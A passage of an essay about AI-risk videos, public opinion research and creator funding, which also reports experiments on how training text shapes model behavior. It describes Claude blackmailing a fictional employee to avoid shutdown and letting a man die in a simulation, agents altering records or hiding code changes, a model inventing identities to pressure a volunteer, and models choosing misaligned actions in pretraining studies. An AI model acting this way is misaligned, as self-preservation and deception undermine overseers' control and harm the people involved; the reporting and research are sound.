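Reading about AI catastrophe did not consistently lower people's concern about present harms. One result fits the distraction claim: in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and even if all were false, about three would pass the usual threshold by chance. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop. Even people who had just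 read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, which fear of extinction uses up. Institutions may work differently, and a survey of individuals can't settle whether they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether such stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to rival AI camps has polarized the field and undermined policy, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

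### What the public worries about most

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the foundation's research, which tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people.

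They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. People ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But around 60% tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI. Both findings can be true, because someone can express concern about a danger when asked about it alone and still rank it last among several.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the message test can't show which is right. The first also leaves unexplained why millions of people choose to watch videos about extinction. Perhaps those viewers are unusual, or perhaps people enjoy frightening stories without wanting to act on them.

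The researchers are advocates, and their paper argues for a campaign strategy, but they had little reason to invent a result that is awkward for people who want the public to take extinction seriously. A bigger limitation is that they ran the five-country survey in June 2025, a month before AI in Context released its video about *AI 2027* and about four months before Spartz's "murder" video, so it can't show whether either video changed anyone's priorities.

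### Text, video and what people do afterward

A smaller study, which Wilson posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a much larger effect. Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, which took about three minutes on average. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation.

These percentages are weak evidence. Wilson didn't measure concern beforehand or include a group that read about something else, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher is hoping for. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of how AI might take its goals too literally scored lowest, but each text had only 25 readers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

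The studies by Wilson and by Hoes and Gilardi used text, not video. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys included some YouTube videos, but the 22% average is for media coverage in general. The emails that Siliconversations viewers sent to their representatives are better evidence that a video can lead people to act, since sending an email takes more effort than ticking a box. However, the video asked viewers to send those emails, and many of them may already have been worried.

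A film can probably influence people more than five headlines can. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as one that mobilized the public. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has memories of an AI takeover.

None of these studies reports how anxious people felt, and none compares an exaggerated account with an accurate one. Hoes and Gilardi used soberly written headlines about alarming subjects. We can say with some confidence that reading about AI catastrophe makes people somewhat more worried about it, at least for a short time. But we don't know how much more Spartz's viewers worry because he said "literally tried to murder" and left out that the victim was fictional.

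### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail over a fence at Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and told guards he wanted to kill everyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and local charges, including attempted murder, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that authorities say he had written about AI's supposed risk to humanity.

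Within days, people in the industry and the government blamed those who warn of extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", as Fortune (2026) reports. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The investor Garry Tan went furthest in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the predictable result of an ideology built from manifestos, books and posts on the chat platform Discord.

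The suspect talked about YouTube in a remote interview with Longview Investigations in January 2026, about ten weeks before the attack. Its reporters had noticed his posts about violence on a Discord server. He said he became a keen YouTube viewer after getting an iPad at about age ten, and moved from clips of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro to supporting Bernie Sanders before he found videos of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said the arguments of Yudkowsky and two other campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, "really got me into it".

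The Last Invention's *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), the podcast version of the interview, gives more detail on the sequence of events. The interviewee liked watching debates and hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but thought Yudkowsky's opponents seldom answered the main arguments. He began arguing in YouTube comments, then with his parents. His mother suggested he join an organization, and in 2024 he joined PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. A Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

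If his account is right, YouTube was one of the places where he encountered these ideas. According to NonZero Newsletter, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter criticizing AI alarmism, reads his Discord posts as evidence of "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. This is a reasonable description of his interests, but it is much harder to know whether he would have become violent without that talk.

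One suspect's case isn't enough to establish whether the videos raised the risk of violence. That would require comparing rates of violence among people who watched them and similar people who didn't. Millions of people have heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and hardly any have attacked anyone. But if the videos pushed even one viewer in five million toward violence, people could be harmed, and no survey would be large enough to detect the effect.

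His state of mind makes the case even harder to interpret. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The journalist who interviewed him in January found him "earnest" and "cogent". Psychosis could have led him to violence over some other cause, or made him more susceptible to this one.

He doesn't mention Species, Digital Engine or any content farm in the interview. The people he names, including Yudkowsky, were making their own arguments, so they weren't exaggerating someone else's. If those arguments did influence him, an accurate video about them could have done so too, and better fact-checking on YouTube wouldn't have helped.

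Opponents of Lehane and Krishnan replied that AI executives had issued similar warnings. Gizmodo notes that the same executives are now telling everyone else to calm down. Longview Investigations notes that Moreno-Gama's view of the risk resembles public statements by leading researchers and even some of the executives he allegedly targeted.

Yudkowsky and PauseAI both condemned the attack. Moderators on PauseAI's Discord server had earlier warned Moreno-Gama over an ambiguous message, according to The Decoder (2026). The group argues that people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone, but this argument serves its own interests, and Moreno-Gama's membership hardly supports it. Some people who encourage work on AI risk share part of Lehane's concern. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of the nonprofit Kairos, said it was time to think about how to stop debates on AI safety from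 inspiring extremism.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

The evidence that frightening stories affect AI models is more direct, because researchers can train one model with a set of texts and another without it.

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post from May 2026, gives two possible explanations for the behavior in the blackmail experiment. Post-training may have accidentally rewarded misconduct, or the model may have learned it in pretraining and post-training failed to remove it.

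Anthropic concluded that the second explanation was largely right. Almost all of its safety training had consisted of chats, but in the blackmail test the model was acting as an agent that could send emails on its own. When its safety training didn't cover a situation, Claude tended to rely on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would act in a dramatic story.

Anthropic said on X that the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted by Leistner in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. In the more careful technical version of the post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

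Two pieces of evidence point to pretraining as the source of the misconduct. During a smaller version of the post-training, misconduct fell slightly and then leveled off, so post-training doesn't seem to have been causing it. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was given a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had learned good behavior partly as a trait of one character. Neither result shows which texts taught it the bad behavior.

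Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, more than four months before Spartz uploaded his video about the model's blackmail, so the model can't have learned the behavior from that video.

### Training the behavior away

In their first attempt to reduce misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept the responses in which the AI refused to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average misconduct rate across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

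The researchers then produced responses in which the AI also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Since the AI didn't face the dilemma itself in these conversations, the model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass the test.

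In another experiment, more directly about stories, researchers trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

This shows that fiction can change how a model acts, but it is weaker evidence that fiction about evil AI caused the original problem. Stories about good AI might counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else, such as the many accounts of real people blackmailing each other.

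According to Anthropic, Claude's run of zero scores on the test began with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its score is weaker evidence than the zeros of later models, which had not. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on such scenarios and scored close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

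A model that blackmails no one in 100 runs could still have a true blackmail rate as high as about 3%. Newer models may also recognize this famous test because descriptions of it were in their pretraining data. Other kinds of misconduct have continued. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes simulated workplaces in which agents altered records or hid changes to code. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer.

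### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI makes models worse by training four small models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out nearly all discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

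The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers would want. In one scenario, inspired by *AI 2027*, an AI chooses whether to design its successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the scenarios, so the researchers could test whether any effect spread to the others.

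| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped. But the filter removed news, fiction and research about AI as well as text about evil robots, so the result doesn't show that removing the frightening text caused the improvement.

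Adding frightening text raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the scenarios the documents covered, and not at all on the others. Each question had two answers, so random guessing would produce misaligned choices 50% of the time, and the 51% rate may reflect a lack of preference more than a tendency toward misconduct. After post-training, the model trained on the extra stories about bad AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. However, some of the harm lasted when they added such text only near the end of pretraining.

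Stories about good AIs had a much larger effect, which persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues caution that their models were far smaller than commercial ones, that they used simple post-training, and that they tested which of two options a model picks rather than what it does with an email account. Their study and Anthropic's both provide evidence that training a model on text about AIs affects how it behaves. That evidence is fairly strong, but the evidence that more frightening stories make a finished model more dangerous is mixed.

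### Blame and the share due to YouTube

Critics thought Anthropic was making excuses. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes accuses the company of blaming the internet instead of its own poor training, and says that avoiding such problems is an AI company's job.

The criticism is fair when applied to the sentence on X that blamed internet text, but in the next sentence Anthropic conceded that its post-training "wasn't making it better". In its longer posts, Anthropic admits that safety training had left a gap and mostly describes how it filled that gap. Both explanations can be true, since the behavior may have started with internet text that Anthropic, not science fiction writers, chose to train on and then failed to counteract.

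Nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from YouTube. Videos could reach a model through transcripts, or through articles and blog posts about them. One blogger, for example, published the full text of Spartz's video. But Anthropic blames internet text in general, and Tice and colleagues didn't separate video transcripts from novels, news stories or safety research. YouTube's share could be close to zero, because people had been writing about murderous machines for decades before these channels existed.

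A researcher could test this by training two small models that differ only in whether their training data includes transcripts of AI-risk videos. If the transcripts matter, developers could add examples of AI behaving well, which worked far better in Tice and colleagues' experiment than filtering out text about AI. Asking creators not to discuss AI risk would be harder to justify, and the same request would apply to Anthropic, whose report on the blackmail experiment is also internet text about an AI that tries to save itself.

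## How AI safety creators respond

Drew Spartz was advising other safety creators when he described how the word "murder" had rescued his blackmail video. They don't all follow his example. Some use alarming titles and publish their sources, while others spend their money on production and checking. Several organizations pay or train people to make videos about AI danger, and a few creators turn down such money or publish rebuttals. Creators with different approaches also help each other. 80,000 Hours, which makes the fairly careful AI in Context videos, thanks both Spartz and John Leaver of Digital Engine for their advice.

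### An alarming title with a list of sources

Each timestamp in Spartz's *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* matches an on-screen note, so a viewer who doubts a claim can pause the video and find the link.

The list also makes his weaker claims easy to spot. Spartz says that newer versions of GPT "get even better at persuasion and manipulation", and cites an Engadget story about researchers who secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit. That experiment can show that AI comments persuade people, but not that each version of GPT is better at it than the last. He also claims that OpenAI relies on weaker AIs to train its stronger ones, and links to general research on models that judge other models. Both claims may be true, but these sources don't establish them.

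A citation also makes a claim look more reliable to the many people who will never check the source. Spartz's false statement that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail has a citation with page numbers, which probably makes it sound more convincing.

### Nine weeks and 200 comments

AI in Context spent about nine weeks on its *AI 2027* video and eleven on its Grok video. Writing takes three or four of those weeks and is the main limit on how many videos the channel can release. The team shows its work to colleagues at 80,000 Hours, outside volunteers and technical advisers. During editing, it keeps separate versions for internal comments, graphics and outside review. A typical round of feedback brings more than 200 comments, and the technical advisers must approve the video before launch.

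This process still did not catch the omission of Kokotajlo's wrong predictions, which may be partly because many of the comments concern pace and pictures. Volunteers for a channel about AI risk also probably share most of its views, and a reviewer who doubted *AI 2027* would have been more likely to ask what its lead author had got wrong before. The team was also working on both scripts until the last minute, and late changes usually get less scrutiny.

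A creator working alone could hardly match AI in Context's videos, each of which took about 450 hours of staff time by the channel's estimate. Changing one word in a title takes almost no time. The videos' polish also led some commenters to guess that Aric Floyd, the human presenter, was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

Nobody knows how this work affects viewers. 80,000 Hours counts views and hours watched but lacks good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently afterward. When a commenter from an animal charity asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the team replied that it had no final measure yet and that this was its biggest open question.

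### Borrowing other people's audiences

ControlAI, whose own channel has only about 8,000 views, pays creators who already have an audience. Besides the collaboration that got 1.6 million views, it sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel that Hank Green hosts, and that episode got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. ControlAI reports 14 videos in 2025 with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, and says its campaign led to more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers.

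These totals don't show how many of the messages came from the videos. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) compares two of them. The Siliconversations video "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" promoted a ControlAI tool for writing to representatives and led to about 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI's video with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views, which at the same rate would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organizations, that it produced far fewer than the Siliconversations video.

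Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations spent the whole video urging people to write, while a general video with a link underneath gives most viewers nothing specific to do. This is plausible, though the two channels also have different audiences. Even 2,000 emails would be only about 1% of the messages ControlAI counted, so most must have come from elsewhere.

The Siliconversations title is very sensational but partly accurate, since sending the email takes about 17 seconds. It is less clear whether one email could stop AI from killing anyone.

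### Grants and fellowships

The Future of Life Institute funds creators directly through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. It prefers people who already have a following and will cover AI regularly. Its examples of suitable projects include daily AI news on TikTok and a newsletter that explains safety research. The institute plans to spend $100,000 a month, the Inquirer reports.

The institute's only stated condition for successful applicants is that they disclose its support, and it states no rule on accuracy. In September 2026 it began to prioritize three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace" people, harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and ways humans could lose control of advanced AI. Someone can cover all three accurately, but the priorities give applicants a reason to look for bad news about AI.

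The Frame Fellowship trains creators in San Francisco. Austin Chen, one of its two founders, had worked with Marcus Abramovitch to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels. In an earlier pitch, Mox, a workspace that helps run the fellowship, called AI safety videos "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", meaning a chance to buy attention for much less than it is worth. Mox estimated that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes.

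The Frame Fellowship chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants for its first session, from January to March 2026. They made over 260 pieces of content, with an estimated seven million views, according to the fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, though a few popular ones probably account for much of the total. Their mentors included Robert Miles, AI in Context and Spartz, so the fellows heard from both careful and alarming creators.

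The fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, including jobs. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70% women, mostly discusses AI in relation to work. At the closing event, Jeffrey Ladish told the fellows to drop the technical vocabulary of AI safety, because "no one will understand you". His own breakthrough came when he started saying "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars and Ubers.

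Ladish's advice on vocabulary is sound, and he was stating his own opinion, so he wasn't exaggerating anyone's research. But a creator who copies the line may leave out the "might", or may not know enough to answer the obvious next question. Most of the fellows were new to the subject and had only eight weeks to learn it while making a couple of dozen videos each.

Frame's founders concluded that the program should be longer, with clearer schedules, more staff, and closer work with mentors, and that it should focus on making and testing more videos. None of these lessons is about accuracy. About 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from organizations such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, so many will continue to depend on groups that campaign on AI risk.

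The second session, from September to November 2026, had 14 fellows. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists several experienced journalists and an AI researcher who makes videos meant to separate evidence from opinion, which should help with accuracy. It also lists a reality-TV producer planning a show called "10 Humans vs AI". At least six of the fellows planned to work with AI safety organizations on those groups' own projects.

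### Creators who say no

On September 5, 2026, the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder released a video about an offer she had refused. According to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a lobbying agency offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity, but wouldn't tell her who was paying. The agency had already written the script, which specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look.

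Nobody has traced the money, so the story depends on Hossenfelder's account. If it is right, the sponsor was secret and the creator had little say over the script, unlike in the Future of Life Institute's program. Even if she had taken the money and checked the papers herself, viewers would have mistaken the script for her own judgment.

Carl Brown, who runs the channel Internet of Bugs, says ControlAI contacted him about working together and that he disliked what he found when he looked into the group. He later criticized the group's SciShow episode in a video titled *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*.

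In the video's description, Brown disputes a comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project. He also promises to check claims about OpenAI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and Anthropic's tests on biological weapons. He calls the errors "lies" and offers viewers the "biggest lie" two minutes in. A lie is deliberate, and the description gives no evidence that Green knew anything he said was false. Brown therefore promotes his rebuttal much as sensational videos are promoted, by making the subject's conduct seem more deliberate than the evidence shows.

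### The argument for alarming titles

Creators seldom write out their whole case for an alarming title, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI poses a serious danger that people should know about.
2. Too few people watch careful videos about it.
3. An alarming title attracts people who would otherwise watch something else.
4. The video then informs them.

AI agents attacked real companies and volunteers in 2026, which is reason enough to inform the public even if forecasts of extinction are wrong. But this doesn't justify describing an attempted murder without saying that the victim was fictional. Viewers who find that out later may also doubt the incidents that did happen.

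AI in Context has reached millions of people with careful videos, but it may not be possible to do this cheaply. ControlAI reached more people when it moved from its own channel to other people's. A single video then drew about 200 times the total audience of its whole channel, a far larger gain than the few percent that headline experiments found from a negative word. The gain may not be due only to the borrowed audience, because ControlAI's partners also used alarming titles and were better at making videos.

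Some safety creators are bothered by how people respond after hearing the argument, and more viewers wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator*, Shapira complains that Miles has been warning people for over a decade, yet the world treats the subject as an interesting puzzle and not an emergency. A more sensational title might do little to change that response.

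The best-known evidence that the title brings people in is Spartz's own story, which has no comparison group. An accurate title about AI models that let a man die in a simulation is alarming too, so to justify "literally attempted murder", Spartz would have to show that the exaggeration brings in people whom the accurate version wouldn't.

### What viewers hear before they leave

The claim that the video informs people depends on how long they watch. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Spartz says viewers watch about a third of a video on average, so the average viewer of his 14-minute blackmail video probably sees roughly the first four and a half minutes. The source list shows what comes before and after that point.

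| Time | What Spartz tells viewers |
|---|---|
| 0:02 | An AI blackmailed an employee |
| 0:16 | An AI "literally tried to murder" an employee |
| 0:39 | Anthropic was running an "experimental sting operation" |
| 2:06 | Claude and Gemini chose blackmail over 95% of the time |
| 4:12 | The "most murderous" models let the man die over 90% of the time |
| 5:21 | An instruction cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37% |
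| 9:50 | Claude behaved differently when it said it was in a test |

Most people who click probably learn that this was an experiment, as long as they stay for 40 seconds. But the average viewer leaves before hearing that a simple instruction prevented more than half of the blackmail. This detail would make the danger seem more manageable, and Spartz could easily have put it next to the 95% figure.

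Many YouTube viewers leave in the first minute while others finish the video, so the typical viewer may well watch less than the average.

A careful script can't correct the impression a title leaves on people who scroll past the video. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that people click 5% of the times they are shown the title. To get ten million views, YouTube would have to show the title 200 million times, and 190 million of those would not lead to a view. Some people would see the title more than once, but it would still reach far more people than the script.

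The argument therefore gives creators a good reason to use an alarming title if it is true, but much less reason if it is false, because a false title will mislead far more people than will stay long enough to hear the qualifications.

### Methods that work for any message

One critic of Digital Engine's Stephen Fry video, a commenter who takes AI risk seriously, objected instead that frightening footage and chatbot replies the makers had prompted to be "blunt" would persuade people equally well of a false claim. Someone convinced by these methods would therefore have learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

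The critic suspected that people on the forum would rightly have attacked an equally misleading video that argued against AI risk, yet this one had received only praise. The comparison is a useful test for any creator, because someone who thinks it is fine to exaggerate for a good cause has to accept that opponents also think their cause is good. A lobbyist who sincerely believes that regulation would lead to deaths by delaying medical research could use almost the same argument to defend alarming titles.

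Other methods work better for true claims than for false ones. A link to the original paper helps a creator if the paper supports the claim and embarrasses them if it doesn't. An interview with a well-informed opponent has a similar effect. Spartz's video uses both kinds of method, with a title that could promote any claim, true or false, and a source list that lets viewers check what he says.

The critic conceded that public communication involves a trade-off between being accurate and being entertaining or persuasive. The critic had written an introduction to AI risk that avoided manipulative methods, and it hadn't spread widely. The critic said the Fry video was misleading and shouldn't be recommended, but didn't claim that it should never have been made.

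The objection applies more to the prompted chatbot replies, which viewers took for evidence, than to good lighting, a clear story or a likable presenter. Those techniques would also help a false message, but they don't give viewers a false belief about the subject.

### Who pays for a warning

Critics outside the AI safety community object more to funding than to video titles. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks told his followers on X that wealthy donors had created the public's distrust of AI through a $1 billion plot. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a newsletter writer who studies the funding of groups that warn about AI.

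The donors and grants are real, but they don't explain the public's distrust very well. Many of these groups have spent years warning about extinction, yet the Seismic Foundation found that the public still ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. If their campaign had created the distrust, we would expect extinction, its main message, to rank higher.

*The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) makes a narrower and stronger point about a documentary that opened in cinemas in March 2026. The film gradually adopts the views of Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, whom it presents as standing between the two camps. But the center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers deciding whether to trust Harris as a moderate would have wanted to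 know this.

Weiss-Blatt is less convincing on another of the film's claims, that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She calls it false because consumer protection, employment and many other laws already cover AI. But most of those laws cover sandwich shops too, so listing them doesn't show which is more regulated.

fromjason.xyz's essay *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) sharply criticizes the sponsored SciShow episode "We've Lost Control of AI". In an ordinary sponsored video, the essay argues, a reviewer discusses a tablet and then pauses to advertise a screen protector, but in this case "The video itself is the advertisement." ControlAI paid for the whole episode, Green recommended ControlAI at the end, and the description encouraged viewers to use the group's campaign tools.

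Green also read out a well-known one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but he left out the word "extinction". The essay suggests that he wanted viewers to be worried enough to click but not enough to ask questions. He may instead have found the word too extreme. Either way, he cited the signatories' authority while changing their statement in a way that made the danger sound milder.

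The essay wrongly denies that several Nobel laureates signed the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes in 2024, so Green's description was right.

The essay also quotes Brown, who says ControlAI feels like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The theory is that talk of extinction will lead governments to require licenses that only the largest companies can afford. This could happen, since big companies usually cope with regulation better than small ones. But political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI are spending heavily against the AI safety community, which they probably wouldn't do to an ally. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't trying to help the companies. He added that many advocates may be "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures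 that would hurt them.

Safety groups can also find it hard to satisfy all their critics. The essay faults Green for leaving out extinction, while Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, describes the move away from extinction as a change of tactics by "doomers" whose earlier message had failed. Both criticisms can be fair, but a group that addresses one invites the other.

### Green's reply and money on the other side

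Green replied in a statement to the Inquirer that he wanted to show his viewers a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of the industry's hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that he takes all these views seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

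This is a good answer to the charge that Green is anyone's mouthpiece, but it doesn't help someone who saw only the SciShow episode, which had one sponsor and one message. His doubts also make the episode look odder, because viewers heard a trusted host deliver a warning paid for by a group that campaigns about AI extinction, without learning that he leans toward calling the idea silly.

The AI industry's supporters also pay for posts, often less openly. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money to promote articles friendly to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment. Model Republic isn't neutral either, since it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that hosts one of Frame's fellows. Huxiu reports that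 Build American AI, an industry-backed group, pays creators $5,000 for an optimistic post, while the Future of Life Institute has spent $8 million on advertising in key states.

YouTube announced in September 2026 that it would start labeling sponsored videos whose creators hadn't declared the deal, according to PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*. Viewers can learn from a label that someone paid for the video, but not who wrote the script or whether the host agrees with it.

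### Correcting a video after it spreads

A published correction doesn't stop people from repeating a claim. In the documentary, the director asks about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, "And nobody taught it to do that?" Ladish replies that the model "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt points out that a fact-check explaining how the researchers had engineered the scenario was already available. Ladish may have given the interview before the fact-check appeared, but the filmmakers could have added a line of text. The film's trailer alone has 5.8 million views on YouTube.

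Corrections also tend to come after most people have watched the video. AI in Context says views of both its 2025 videos had tailed off by December. As a hypothetical example, suppose a video gets 80% of its views in the first month, and the creator adds a correction at the start of the second. At most 20% of views could include the correction. If it is in the description, which one viewer in 50 reads, it reaches 0.4% of the total. This is why checking a script before release does more good than correcting the video later.

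People may keep relying on a false claim even after they see it corrected. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less often when the correction gave them another cause, such as arson.

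This laboratory experiment used short texts, and YouTube viewers may respond differently. But it suggests that "the AI did not really attempt murder" would be a poor correction to Spartz's video, because it leaves viewers wondering why the models did what they did. A better correction would explain that the executive was fictional and that the researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

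Spartz is better placed than any outside critic to reach people with a correction. He can change the title in a few seconds, as he did when the video flopped, and everyone who came across the video afterward would see the new title. He could also pin a comment under the video and tell his 300,000 subscribers about the error in his next video. These steps wouldn't reach most of the people who have already watched, since many of them don't subscribe.
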